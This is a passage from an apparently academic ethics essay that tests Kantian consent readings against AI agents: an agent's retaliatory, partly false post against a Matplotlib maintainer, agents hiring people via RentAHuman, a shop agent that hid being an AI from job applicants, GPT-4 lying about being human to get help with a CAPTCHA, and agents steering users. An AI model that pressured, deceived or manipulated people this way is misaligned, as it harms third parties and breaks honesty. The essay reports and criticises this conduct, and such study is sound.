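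Shambaugh had other reasons for closing the request. He explained in a follow-up article that he had found the possible improvement himself and had spent longer describing it than making the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn by doing it. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

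About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly from people who had followed a link straight to its post. The news site Ars Technica then ran an article about the affair with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him. It later retracted the article.

It is still uncertain whether a human ordered the attack. Shambaugh found that the agent published its post eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity, so nobody can have been steering it the whole time. An anonymous operator then came forward. According to The Decoder, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself, denied commissioning the post or reading it before publication, and apologised. In an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, Shambaugh said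 he thought this account was probably true.

### Whether anyone used the maintainer

Perhaps the agent was only lashing out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a man who frowns at someone approaching him may not be using her, since he may just be showing that she is unwelcome. If the agent's post was like the frown, it attacked Shambaugh but did not use him.

However, the agent put the link where Shambaugh would see it, in the discussion of its own code. He took the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the change, and told Weiss that the AI had gone "through a human to get to its goal". This seems the better interpretation, though the agent may also have been retaliating. The agent also used him, whether or not he gave in, as an example to turn readers against policies like Matplotlib's.

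The operator had been using the maintainers from the start. The plan to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects relied on maintainers to review the agent's submissions, but nobody had told them about the experiment.

### The readings applied to the attack

The actual consent reading condemns the agent's attack because Shambaugh didn't agree to it. But it would also condemn a human contributor who wrote a fair and accurate post criticising his decision, hoping to change his mind and get her code accepted. She would be using him too, and she might well leave the post up if he objected. Critics don't need permission from the people they criticise, so the lack of consent can't be what was wrong with the agent's post.

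The two posts differ under the possible consent reading. The human critic gives Shambaugh reasons and leaves the decision to him. The agent tried to make him worse off if he refused, and its invented details could persuade only readers who didn't know they were false. Korsgaard would say that it was manipulating people instead of appealing to their reason.

This answer depends on what the agent was trying to do, since Shambaugh could refuse, and did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case, in which a salesperson threatens to tell the whole office that his manager is a lesbian unless she gets him the latest sales leads. Nearly everyone already knows, so she takes the threat for an ill-advised joke, and she gives him the leads because company policy entitles him to them. He would pass a test based only on her situation, which is odd. It would be just as odd to clear the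 agent because Shambaugh has, as he told Weiss, "a bit of a thick skin".

Shambaugh couldn't share the end of getting this code accepted, because he was keeping the task for a beginner and wouldn't give that up. So the shared-ends reading rules out the attack, but it would also rule out a polite request to reconsider, which has the same proximate end. Kerstein's hybrid doesn't rule out the request, because anyone making it can reasonably believe that the maintainer can refuse.

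Parfit's test gives the right answer for a better reason. A maintainer has some reason to accept accurate public criticism, because it helps keep people in his position honest, but hardly any reason to accept false claims about his character for the sake of slightly faster code.

Fahmy's duty-based account condemns the post only if it violated a duty to Shambaugh. Libel law may not supply one, because Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't consider the post libellous. He even thought that people should be free to protest in this way when someone rejects them for what they are. A duty of respect is a better candidate, since the post belittled Shambaugh much as the man in Fahmy's example ridicules his colleague. If machines can't owe anyone respect, we have to ask whether the operator violated that duty. The agent's personality file instructed it to be opinionated and stand up for itself, and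 the operator left it largely unsupervised. That was careless, but the operator apparently had no plan that involved attacking Shambaugh, so the attack wasn't a case of the operator using him.

The experiment *was* the operator's plan, and here the missing consent does matter. The volunteers had stated the terms on which they would review code, and the operator took their time on other terms. Parfit's test might permit this if the results were useful and each review took only a few minutes. The actual consent reading better explains the complaint the volunteers could make, which is that the operator took time that was theirs to offer.

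### Emailing and phoning strangers

A woman asks an agent to find a part for her old washing machine, and it emails or phones twenty shops. It uses everyone who answers, much as a tourist uses a passer-by when he asks for directions.

A tourist who asks a passer-by for help takes up some of her attention before she has agreed to anything, and nobody minds. He can't ask permission first, because that would take up her attention too. The bare actual consent account therefore forbids all first contact between strangers, including the contact they need to consent to anything. Kleingeld could avoid this by presuming consent to one short question, since there is no way to ask beforehand. What the agent may do next depends on the answer. If a shop tells it to stop, it can no longer presume consent to another reminder.

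The possible consent reading requires only that the shopkeeper can ignore the email or hang up, and that he knows what he would be refusing. An agent with a human-sounding voice may keep him on the line only because he thinks he is talking to a person. The agent fails Korsgaard's test if its plan depends on that mistake, but passes if he would have answered a machine just as readily, even though it never said it was one.

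The shopkeeper wants to sell parts, so he can share the end of finding out whether he has this one. Someone who gets an insurance call at home may want a quiet evening, in which case she can't share the end of keeping her on the phone. Parfit's test is more lenient, because even she might have sufficient reason to accept a call that takes ten seconds and could save her money.

But if a thousand principals each have an agent make one such call, each call may pass the test even though together they make her phone useless. Matplotlib's volunteers already had a version of this problem, and Shambaugh told Weiss that the amount of "slop" had grown at least severalfold. It would be better to apply Parfit's test to the general practice of letting agents contact people whenever a single contact would do little harm. People probably don't have sufficient reason to consent to that practice. On Fahmy's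 account, we would instead ask whether people have a right to be left alone, and how far that right extends may depend on the law.

### Recording a meeting

An AI agent joins a video meeting to take notes for one of the four people there. She usually wants to know what the other three said, so the agent uses them. If she wanted a record only of her own remarks, the agent would affect the others without using them, because it wouldn't need their words. They have agreed to talk to her, and she could have taken notes by hand, but she can search a recording, replay it and send it to people who weren't there.

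The readings require different things of her:

- *Actual consent.* Everyone has to agree to the recording, because agreeing to talk is not agreeing to that. If a junior employee says nothing when her manager's agent joins, it is doubtful that she has agreed.
- *Possible consent.* It is enough to announce the recording and give people a real chance to have it switched off. A secret recording fails O'Neill's test, since nobody can refuse it. It fails Korsgaard's only if the plan depends on secrecy, for example because the user hopes that people will be indiscreet. If she just wants accurate notes, she passes, which seems too lenient.
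- *Shared ends.* Everybody can want accurate minutes, but a supplier can hardly want his customer to collect his slips of the tongue for use against him.
- *Rational consent.* Most colleagues have sufficient reason to accept a record of a routine meeting. Someone who mentions an illness may not.
- *Duty-based.* The answer depends on whether people have a right not to be recorded. Some American states let any participant record a conversation, while others, including California, generally require everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential.

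The user can satisfy all five by asking at the start and switching the agent off if anyone objects, as long as the people she asks feel free to object.

### Sharing a group photograph

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, discusses an agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. Whether the agent uses the friends depends on why Alice wants to post the picture. If she is showing off a new coat and would be just as happy with the others cropped out, the agent doesn't use them, just as the bomber pilot doesn't use the bystanders he harms. If she wants people to see that one of her friends is famous, she needs that friend in the picture, so the agent uses him.

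Regardless of this distinction, Singh thinks that the agent should make sure everyone in the picture consents to sharing it, and that ideally anyone an action might adversely affect should consent to it. This goes further than the mere-means prohibition, which protects only people whom someone uses. It is the better rule for photographs. If one friend has told her employer that she is ill, a picture of her at a party does her the same harm whether Alice posted it to show the coat or to show her friends.

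If the agent does use this friend, Kleingeld's account requires it to ask her first, because smiling for a camera isn't agreeing to publication. The possible consent reading also requires this in practice, because if Alice's agent only offered to take the picture down on request, the employer might have seen it by then.

The friend also can't share the end of showing people whom Alice spent the evening with, and she doesn't have sufficient reason to consent to it. But the agent knows nothing about her employer and can't find out without asking her. So an agent that tried to follow Parfit's principle would often have to ask people, even though the principle doesn't require their actual consent.

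Singh suggests that the agent may have a formal duty to the friends that reflects Alice's moral duty not to exploit them. This helps Fahmy's account apply to machines, because even if the agent can't owe the friends anything, Alice can, and the agent is acting for her.

### Whether using data about people is using them

In all these cases the agent also handles information about people, and doing so may or may not count as using them. Kleingeld's argument about theft, which relies on how closely property is related to its owner, might extend to a recording of someone's voice, but is harder to extend to the fact that a person once changed a line of code in a public project.

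What the agent does with the information seems to matter more than how closely the information relates to the person. MJ Rathbun used Shambaugh when it turned his old contributions against him, whether or not it had already used him by reading them. Another agent that reads the same contributions to learn how Matplotlib draws an axis needs nothing more from him. It benefits from his work without using him, as the runner benefits from the stranger's singing.

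Suppose an employer's agent compiles a profile of a job applicant from what it finds online. The agent doesn't need her to do anything, but the profile is about her and may keep her from getting the job. On Kerstein's definition, it is unclear whether the agent has done something "to or with" her.

We can object to the profile without settling this. Singh cites Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy norms should follow the contexts in which people share information. On that view, a patient can complain if what she told her doctor reaches her employer, even if nobody used her. Shambaugh worries that a chatbot reviewing his next job application will find the agent's post and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. That would be unfair to him whether or not it counted as using him.

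### Asking everyone

Applied strictly, Singh's ideal would stop an agent from doing much. It would also have stopped Shambaugh from closing the request, because that adversely affected the operator. Woodgate and Ajmeri (2022), in *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems*, mention a smart home agent that has to decide when to put the heating on. If one resident is too hot and another too cold, whatever the agent does, including nothing, will adversely affect one of them. Parfit raised the same problem for the Veto Principle. If we require consent only from people the agent uses, the heating and the closed request are no longer a problem, but the emails, the meetings and many of the photographs still are.

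Presumed consent won't help much, because it covers people nobody can ask. An agent can write to all of Alice's friends in seconds, so it has less excuse than a busy person for not asking. But every request takes up someone's attention, and a friend who gets forty requests a day will start approving them without reading them.

Public roles are more useful. A shop invites enquiries and an open-source project invites code, so people who accept the invitation on its terms don't need further permission. Matplotlib invited code only if a human was involved, and being a maintainer doesn't invite strangers to investigate your private life. Being easy to reach also doesn't give someone such a role. Singh describes Hanna Pitkin's criticism of John Locke, who thought that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. If that includes people who reject the government, consent no longer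 distinguishes them from people who accept it. The same problem would arise if having an email address counted as consenting to whatever agents send.

Another answer is to give people an easy way to refuse. In computing, the usual method is "notice and choice", in which a company tells people what information it collects and asks them to agree. Singh traces this method to Alan Westin's work in 1967 and thinks it works badly, because people accept terms that they don't understand and can't negotiate. Under his stricter conditions for valid consent, a person must communicate consent, pay attention, be mentally fit, meet legal requirements such as age, and have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. They must also be free from coercion, and the other party must not mislead or dominate them. The junior employee in the meeting has not communicated consent, and is probably being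 misled or dominated. An agent that has only exchanged emails with a stranger can't easily check most of these conditions.

A refusal also has to reach someone who will act on it. When Shambaugh refused MJ Rathbun's code, he had no way to find the person who could stop the agent. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the bioethicist Adam Schiavi proposes giving each agent an "authority envelope" that limits whom it may contact, for what purposes and with what data. The envelope would also specify when the agent must stop or consult its owner. A publicly named person would authorise these limits, be able to switch the agent off, and answer for its actions, even those that exceeded the limits.

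This would make refusals more effective, because people would know whom to complain to. But the owner sets the limits, so an agent could stay within them and still use people who had refused.

### What developers and the law require

Few rules require consent from everyone an agent uses. American law comes closest in its rules on phone calls. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 generally forbids calling mobile phones with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has expressly consented beforehand. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial. This rule resembles the actual consent reading, and it has an exception for emergencies, in which Kleingeld would presume consent.

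The rule for commercial email is looser. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a business may write to people who never agreed to it, as long as it is honest about who is writing and stops when they opt out. This is close to the possible consent reading. A stricter rule for calls makes sense if a ringing phone disturbs people more than an email does, but that argument gets weaker as agents send more email.

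The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design the systems so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. The rule gives people some of the knowledge that Korsgaard's test requires, but no new power to refuse. The shopkeeper would learn that a machine was calling, but not necessarily why, and Alice's friends would learn nothing because the agent never speaks to them.

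Developers' rules are more like the duty-based account. Anthropic lists three kinds of principal for its Claude models: Anthropic, the operators who build products with Claude, and users. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. Claude should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. These rules apply whether or not the third party has consented to deal with Claude.

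In the 2025 editions of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. This duty, too, can protect people whom nobody is using.

These rules apply only to models whose developers have adopted them. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write a post like MJ Rathbun's if someone asked them through their websites. But OpenClaw agents run on a mix of commercial and open-source models. The software they use is free and already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers, and no company can shut all the agents down.

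## AI agents that give people tasks or agree on their behalf

Unlike Scott Shambaugh, who never agreed to deal with the agent that attacked him, people who take paid jobs from AI agents agree to the jobs. We need to ask what their agreement has to cover and whether it is enough.

Suppose an agent pays a student $25 to photograph a bakery and write down when it opens and closes, without telling her why. The agent might be correcting an online map, or it might be working for the baker's landlord, who hopes to catch the baker closing earlier than her lease allows so that he can evict her. The student buys her bread there and would not want to help evict the baker.

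### Jobs that agents already offer

RentAHuman, a website through which AI agents can hire people, lists more than 787,000 profiles. It suggests sending someone to "inspect a storefront, collect a package, or document an event". Customers set the pay and say what proof they want that the task was done. They can choose a worker themselves or let their agent choose, and the site holds the money until they approve the proof.

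Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job offers publicly listed on the site on 20 February 2026, the month it launched. About a third had come in through channels meant for software. People can use those channels too, but one account posted 20 jobs typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests a program. The median pay was $25. One job was to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Seven others, all posted by one automated system, involved phoning an organisation and sending the answers to a program, apparently without any person reading them. The researchers point out that workers see only the task description, not the purpose of the task.

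### What the student has to know

The table shows whether, on each reading, anyone uses the student merely as a means in four versions of the bakery job. In the version where she thinks a person hired her, the job's purpose is harmless. In the last version, the landlord's agent divides the job among several workers so that none of them will guess its purpose.

| Reading | The job is for a map | The job is for the eviction | She thinks a person hired her | The agent splits the job to hide the eviction |
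|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | No, if she agreed to work without knowing the purpose | Yes | Yes, if it matters to her | Yes |
| Possible consent | No | Yes | Yes, if she would have refused a machine | Yes |
| Shared ends | No | No | No | No |
| Rational consent | No | Depends on how bad the eviction is | No | Depends on how bad the eviction is |
| Duty-based | No | Only if she has a right to know | Only if she has a right to know | Only if she has a right to know |

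The first row is not straightforward, because Kleingeld requires people to know how someone will use them and for what end. If this is taken strictly, the student hasn't properly consented even when the job is for a map, and every customer who hands a courier a sealed envelope is using the courier merely as a means.

Counting only the immediate end, getting the photograph, would avoid this, but it would also mean that the student has consented to her part in the eviction. Kleingeld takes further ends into account too. She says that a rescuer may presume that a jogger consents to resuscitation, but not that she also consents to serve his greater glory.

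A better answer is that people can agree to work without knowing its purpose, as couriers do. The student would then be agreeing to any purpose within limits that she and her employer both understand. Gathering evidence against a shopkeeper she knows probably falls outside those limits. The agent may be unaware that she knows the baker, but it could easily add a sentence to the job description saying that the photographs are for a lease dispute. If it leaves this out because workers might turn the job down, it is not making its use of them conditional on their consent.

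Korsgaard's version of possible consent gives the same answers more simply. The student would photograph the bakery for a map even if she knew about the map. The landlord can get her help only if she doesn't know about the eviction. Somebody else on a site with so many profiles would probably have done the job anyway, but that doesn't justify using the student, and the landlord should hire that person instead.

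The shared-ends reading implies that the landlord doesn't use the student merely as a means, because the student can share his proximate end. Looking only at proximate ends makes sense for the burglar who buys a coffee, since the barista would make the same coffee for anybody, but the landlord commissioned this photograph to use against the baker. Defenders of the reading need to change it to get the eviction case right. One option is to count a further end when someone has designed the task to serve it.

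On the rational consent reading, the test is whether the student would have sufficient reason to help if she knew the purpose. If the baker really is breaking her lease and the landlord badly needs the rent, the student might have sufficient reason. If the landlord is acting out of spite, $25 is hardly enough.

On the duty-based account, withholding information is wrong only if the other person has a right to know it. Buyers don't usually owe sellers an explanation. A man who buys a ladder, for example, needn't tell the shop what he wants it for. It is different if the student asks and the agent lies. OpenAI's GPT-4 told such a lie in a 2023 test. When a hired worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to be a person with poor eyesight who needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software.

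### Splitting the job

The landlord's agent could pay one person to photograph the closed shutters, another to count customers and a third to phone and ask about late opening. None would have reason to suspect an eviction. Mehta and Deshkumar describe a scheme the platform would allow, in which two workers carry out parts of a fraud without knowing of each other, but they didn't find a real case.

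People often do part of a job without knowing what the whole is for. Someone who makes screws may not know which machines they go into, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs her. The workers at the bakery have a complaint because the agent divided the job to stop them from refusing. If it had divided the job only because three people would finish sooner, and would have answered anyone who asked, their position would be much like the screw maker's. On O'Neill's version of possible consent they might still have a complaint, since they can't refuse a part in an eviction they have never heard of, whatever the reason for the split.

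This difference matters for AI agents because they routinely divide up tasks. An agent can easily leave people unaware of what a job is for without planning to, and its principal may not know this has happened. It would be safer to have agents tell every worker what the whole job is for, or say openly that the purpose is confidential. Then we wouldn't have to work out why an agent split the job.

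Splitting a job into smaller tasks also exposes a weakness in the shared-ends reading. Smaller tasks have more innocuous proximate ends, so an agent could pass the test just by dividing the job further. The rational consent reading avoids this problem because the facts workers would need to know include those about one another's tasks.

### When the employer is an AI

Of the 303 job offers that Mehta and Deshkumar examined, 300 were labelled "human", including all of those posted through the channels for software. Workers therefore had no reliable way to tell whether an employer was an AI agent, though they can't be very surprised if one was, since the site advertises itself to AI agents.

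The student may not care who wants a photograph, but people usually care more about who is hiring them for a permanent job. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised on the job site Indeed, held the interviews itself and offered some applicants work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes. It did not always tell applicants that it was an AI. One of the workers, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the interviews, and Luna told him no, according to SFist (2026).

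According to daily.dev's summary, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell other applicants that it was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them. This clearly fails Korsgaard's test, because Luna's plan depended on the applicants not knowing. It is also wrong on Kleingeld's account, at least where the applicant would have minded, since having software as your manager is surely part of how your employer uses you.

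Andon Labs could reply that the applicants lost little, because the company itself employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. That doesn't excuse the silence, but it matters for the duty-based account, which requires somebody who can owe the workers something. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. The Next Web reports that when a worker later lost the job on Luna's recommendation, people at the company reviewed the decision, so the worker at least had someone to dispute it with.

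Workers who do small jobs for strangers online may have nobody to turn to. One of the two researchers who studied the job offers responded to an offer that asked people to follow an Instagram page. He followed it and sent a screenshot as proof, but nobody accepted his application or paid him. If whoever posted the offer never meant to pay, it was a false promise like the one in Kant's example, except that it was made to get labour instead of money, and it is wrong on all five readings. But a single unpaid job doesn't show whether the person or program behind it meant to pay.

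### Agreeing out of need

Telling the student everything won't help much if she needs the $25 to eat. She may take the job and hate doing it, knowing that it could make the baker lose her shop.

The mother who agrees to be a rich man's slave so that he will pay for her children's schooling is also in need. But Kleingeld can condemn that bargain without mentioning need, because a slaveholder claims the power to use a person without her further consent. If the mother instead becomes his servant, she can leave whenever she likes, though he will stop paying the school fees if she does. His use of her now depends on her continuing consent. If her hours and pay are reasonable, there may be nothing wrong with this, since plenty of parents take jobs they dislike to pay for school. But if he makes her work 90 hours a week because he knows she can't afford to leave, he seems to be exploiting her.

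The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that coercing someone means threatening to make them worse off than if you had never dealt with them. By that definition, he isn't coercing her, and sweatshop owners and overcharging water sellers aren't coercing anyone either. Blöser thinks an actual consent account can't properly criticise these owners and sellers, and she makes the same objection about structural injustice.

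Kleingeld replies that such agreement isn't genuine, and she bases this on the maxims of the people who profit. They set wages low or prices high because they know the other side has no other way to get basic necessities.

The objection to the sweatshop owner must be that he takes advantage of his workers' need, not that need by itself spoils consent. Workers in a poor town may need a generous employer's jobs just as badly, and it would be perverse to tell him to hire only people who could do without the money. But if that is the objection, we have to know which wages are exploitative before we can tell whether the sweatshop workers have genuinely consented, and we can't learn that from the idea of consent.

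Kleingeld's focus on maxims suggests a rough test that doesn't require a theory of fair wages. We can ask whether the offer would get worse if the other person became more desperate. This is hard to find out about a human boss, but developers could run the same negotiation many times with an AI agent, varying only how badly the worker seems to need the money, and compare its offers. The test would be worth running because agents can learn a lot about the people they bargain with. At least half of the job offers in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample had drawn 29 or more applications, so an agent could probably have cut the pay on many of them and still found someone to do the work.

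The test can't settle every case. Wages usually fall when many people want the same work, and an employer who follows the market isn't necessarily preying on anyone. An agent that pays everybody the going rate takes no special advantage of the student, but the rate may be low only because people like her have nowhere else to go. Blöser's point about structural injustice is strongest here. Kleingeld's reply is about the maxims of individual exploiters, so it doesn't obviously apply to this case. She could say that the state should make sure nobody has to take such work, which is probably right but gives the agent no guidance in the meantime.

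The possible consent and shared-ends readings do no better. The mother can stop the arrangement by saying no, so it passes the simple version of the possible consent test, although O'Neill would ask whether she could really refuse. The rich man also passes Kerstein's version of the shared-ends test, because although the mother's long hours defeat her other plans, she is willing to give those up for her children.

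Parfit's principle asks what people could rationally agree to if they had the power to choose how others treat them. This makes it less lenient than it first looks, because it isn't enough that anyone has sufficient reason to prefer a bad job to hunger. A mother with that power would compare the 90 hours with everything else the rich man could do, including paying the same fees for an ordinary working week. It is hard to see why she would have sufficient reason to choose the 90 hours. She could also choose to have the fees for nothing, so we need some reason for her to work at all. Parfit could appeal to the interests of the employer, who gains from her work and may need it. The reason is even clearer for someone selling water, since he can't stay in business if he gives it away.

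This explanation of exploitation seems better than Kleingeld's because it allows that the mother genuinely consents. But it requires us to compare her interests with her employer's, and Parfit himself thinks such comparisons are often imprecise.

### Being useful to other people

Some people may find that nobody wants their work on any terms. Martin Sticker discusses this possibility in *The Formula of Humanity and AI Use* (2026), a reply to two philosophers who had argued that students violate a duty to cultivate their own humanity when they use ChatGPT to write humanities essays. Sticker criticises their argument and proposes looking instead at the prohibition on treating other people as mere means. He thinks AI may endanger both the status of some workers as more than mere means and the value of being a means.

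Aylsworth and Castro (2026), in *Using AI, Using Humanity*, defend their argument against his objections, one of which is that their view would absurdly require every student to specialise in the humanities. We needn't choose between the two approaches, since a man might fail himself by having a program write his essay and also fail someone else through the way his agent hires her.

Being useful to others is how most people earn a living, and it is often part of what makes work seem worth doing, so even a Kantian can value being a means. The prohibition on treating people merely as means can't protect this value. If a translator's clients all switch to software, nobody uses her at all, so nobody uses her merely as a means. Any complaint she has must rest on the other half of Kant's formula, the requirement to treat people as ends, which leaves us a good deal of choice about how to help.

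Agents that hire people could reduce this loss. The company behind RentAHuman says in its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator that it expects AI to increase demand for human work. But its home page also invites customers to "Give your AI a body", as if the workers were limbs. A more serious concern than this slogan is that a worker who never learns what a job is for has almost no say in its purpose.

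According to the same profile, the company already uses its service to collect data for AI and robotics firms. A worker who films herself folding shirts for such a firm may be helping to build a machine that will do that work in her place. She might do it for the money anyway, but many people would reject that purpose. If Sticker is right about the value of being a means, she has good reason to want to know about it before she starts.

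### Whose consent "I agree" expresses

Suppose the student has an agent of her own and sends it to spend her $25 at an online shop. The shop asks for permission to keep her address and sell the record of what she buys, and the agent clicks "I agree". The shop wants to use the student rather than her agent, so it needs her consent, and the click counts only if it expresses her consent.

Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, explains that under European law it is always a person who consents, because an agent has no will of its own. If the agent only fills the basket and the student confirms the purchase, the consent is plainly hers. If the agent buys things by itself, she is bound only by purchases within the authority she gave it, unless the shop could reasonably believe it had more. A mistake, fraud or duress can still invalidate her consent. If the agent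 goes beyond her clear instructions, she generally isn't bound, and any claim shifts to the company that supplied the agent.

The shop therefore needs a way to check what authority the agent has. The European Union is introducing a digital identity "wallet" that could carry a statement that an agent may spend up to €100 for a particular person. Without something like this, the shop may not even know whom the agent is acting for. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how requests from agents reach websites through intermediaries that hide the user.

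A spending limit also says nothing about what the shop may do with the student's data. The readings ask for different kinds of authority:

- *Actual consent.* Her instructions have to cover this kind of use. If she told the agent to accept whatever the shop needs to deliver her parcel, that includes her address but not the sale of her records. If she told it to accept anything that lowers the price, she can hardly know what she has agreed to. Kleingeld leaves open whether agreeing to a general policy covers each later application of it, and here the answer decides the case.
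- *Possible consent.* She needs a chance to step in before the shop sells anything. A log that she reads a week later is too late.
- *Shared ends.* What she wants matters more than what she has authorised. She wants the parcel to arrive, so she can share the end for which the shop keeps her address. She can't share the end of selling her records to an insurer that will charge her more.
- *Rational consent.* She doesn't need to have given any authority, as long as she would have sufficient reason to accept the terms. An agent might judge this better than she could, because it will actually read all forty pages. But if she has a right to decide who sells her records, Parfit's Rights Principle requires her actual consent, and the agent needs her authority after all.
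- *Duty-based.* The agent can release the shop only from duties that she could lift herself and has authorised it to lift. No agent can waive a duty that consent cannot lift. There also seem to be duties that she could lift only in person, since hardly anyone would think that a program could agree to surgery or sex for her.

A mixture of the first two arrangements would probably work best. The agent could accept ordinary terms under the student's general instructions and stop to ask about any use of her that she wouldn't expect. It can't agree on behalf of people who never gave it authority. If the terms let the shop copy the student's list of contacts, her consent covers her own details but not her friends'.

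### When one agent hires another

The landlord's agent might pass the bakery job to a second AI agent, which then finds the student. The first agent doesn't wrong the second by hiding the eviction from it. Kant's formula protects rational beings, human or not, but today's agents aren't among them if Wright is correct that machines can't freely choose to do what is right. Until some AI system is a rational being, handing work to another agent raises the question of consent only for the people that agent reaches, here the student and the baker.

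It can still make things worse for them. If the second agent never hears about the eviction and the student asks what the photographs are for, it will truthfully say that it doesn't know. The landlord will have hidden his purpose from her as well as if his agent had split the job, without anyone lying. For her to be able to refuse, each agent has to pass on the purpose with the task, or be able to go back and ask for it.

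## AI agents that shape people's options and beliefs

An agent can also get what it needs from people without hiring them or asking them for anything. One example is the travel program that leaves cheaper hotels off its list so that a customer will book the Grand, a hotel that pays the program's operator a commission. The program could instead set a default by ticking the box for the Grand's €15 breakfast in advance. It could tell the customer about the commission and argue that she should stay at the Grand anyway. Or it could praise the Grand in a chat about her trip without mentioning the commission.

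### When influencing people is using them

All four methods influence the customer, but an agent can influence people without using them. Hotels have to be listed in some order, and people tend to choose from the top of a list, so even an alphabetical list may send more guests to the Abbey than to the Zenith. If the program's plan doesn't rely on that effect, the program isn't using the customer. A box likewise has to start out either ticked or empty. But if the operator ticks it because some customers won't notice, the plan relies on what those customers do, and the operator is using them by both Kerstein's definition and Kleingeld's.

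Persuading someone is using them whenever the persuader needs their change of mind for something, such as a booking or a vote. We can use people's emotions as well as their knowledge or their bodies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a politician who uses his constituents' fear of crime to win support for more law enforcement spending. It is less clear that you use a friend when you talk him out of a bad hotel purely for his own sake, for the same reason that it is unclear whether a rescuer uses the jogger.

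The table shows whether each reading implies that the program uses the customer merely as a means.

| Reading | Ticks the breakfast box, hoping she won't notice | Hides the cheaper hotels | Argues openly and truthfully for the Grand | Praises the Grand but hides the commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual consent | Yes | Yes | No, if it stops when she asks | Yes, if the commission matters to her |
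| Possible consent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it counts on her not knowing |
| Shared ends | Only if she needs the money for something else | Only if she needs the money for something else | Only if she needs the money for something else | Only if she needs the money for something else |
| Rational consent | Probably | Depends on what it costs her | No | Depends on how well the Grand suits her |
| Duty-based | Yes, if she has a right not to pay for extras she didn't choose | Yes, if it owes her an honest search | No | Yes, if it owes her honest advice |

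The shared-ends reading gives the same answer in all four cases because the program's end is always to get her money. People object to the program's method, which is the only thing that changes between the cases.

Hiding options is harder to judge than the table suggests, since every list leaves something out. A baker needn't tell his customers about the bakery across the road, and nobody expects the Grand's own website to mention other hotels. The travel program's omission works because the customer assumes its list came from an honest search. Ranking the Grand first is milder, because she can scroll down, but it depends on a similar mistake if she thinks the top hotel is the best match for her. A label saying the Grand paid for its place would correct that mistake.

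On the rational consent reading, the operator could argue that commissions keep the service free, so a customer who loses €5 a night to a slanted list might have sufficient reason to accept the loss. But an operator who believes this can tell her about the commissions and see whether she keeps using the service.

The duty-based account depends here on what the law or the relationship entitles her to. European consumer law entitles her to a refund for the breakfast, because a 2011 directive requires traders to refund extras that buyers had to opt out of. It is less clear what a program owes someone who uses it for free.

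### The patient who is afraid

Steering people is more tempting when it would do them good. Wright describes a patient who refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, though she knows the treatment would be good for her overall. Wright uses the case to argue against computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI agents learn what people prefer from what they say and do, and then help them get it. Wright argues that the economists' model of preference behind this proposal implies that the patient must be making a mistake that better information would correct. Kantians can more plausibly say that the patient has the information and is giving in to her fear.

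An agent built on the economists' model may conclude that a patient who refuses treatment out of fear "really" wants it. It could then book an appointment that she has to cancel to avoid the treatment, time its reminders for when she is calmest, and leave out the page that describes the pain. Wright's alternative agent would assume that she wants to be well, but not that she has secretly chosen the treatment. It would respect her refusal before offering to help with her fear.

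At first, both agents might tell her about pain relief or suggest that she bring her sister. They differ when she still refuses. The steering agent looks for another way to get her to agree, because it values her agreement only as a way of getting her treated. Wright concludes that it treats her rational agency merely as a means. The agent is trying to get round a decision she has made, whereas the jogger had made no decision for the rescuer to get round. This is a reply to the objection that the agent aims only at her own health and so uses her no more than the rescuer uses the jogger.

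The actual and possible consent readings both forbid the steering. The patient has said no, and the agent continues anyway. Leaving out the page about pain also fails Korsgaard's test, because the omission works only if the patient doesn't know what is missing.

The rational consent reading may allow it, because by stipulation the patient has good reason to have the treatment. Parfit's closest case is surgery before anaesthetics, which patients agreed to in advance because pain would distort their judgement. Fear of pain distorts this patient's judgement in a similar way, and a month ago she could rationally have said, "If I lose my nerve, get me there anyway". Parfit's principle requires only that she could rationally have said this, whether or not she did.

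But the surgical patients did say it, and that surely matters. Parfit acknowledges that his principle may look too paternalistic when an act affects only one person, since we may think that we should treat her as she chooses even if her choice is irrational. His best argument for ignoring what people want came from cases like Earthquake, where saving your leg would have meant somebody else's death, whereas nobody else needs anything from the surgical patients.

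Parfit's later Rights Principle could protect her, because her fear doesn't stop her from understanding the facts. However, the steering agent intends to get a "yes", so her right would have to be to give or refuse genuine consent in Kleingeld's sense, which is consent that nobody has engineered.

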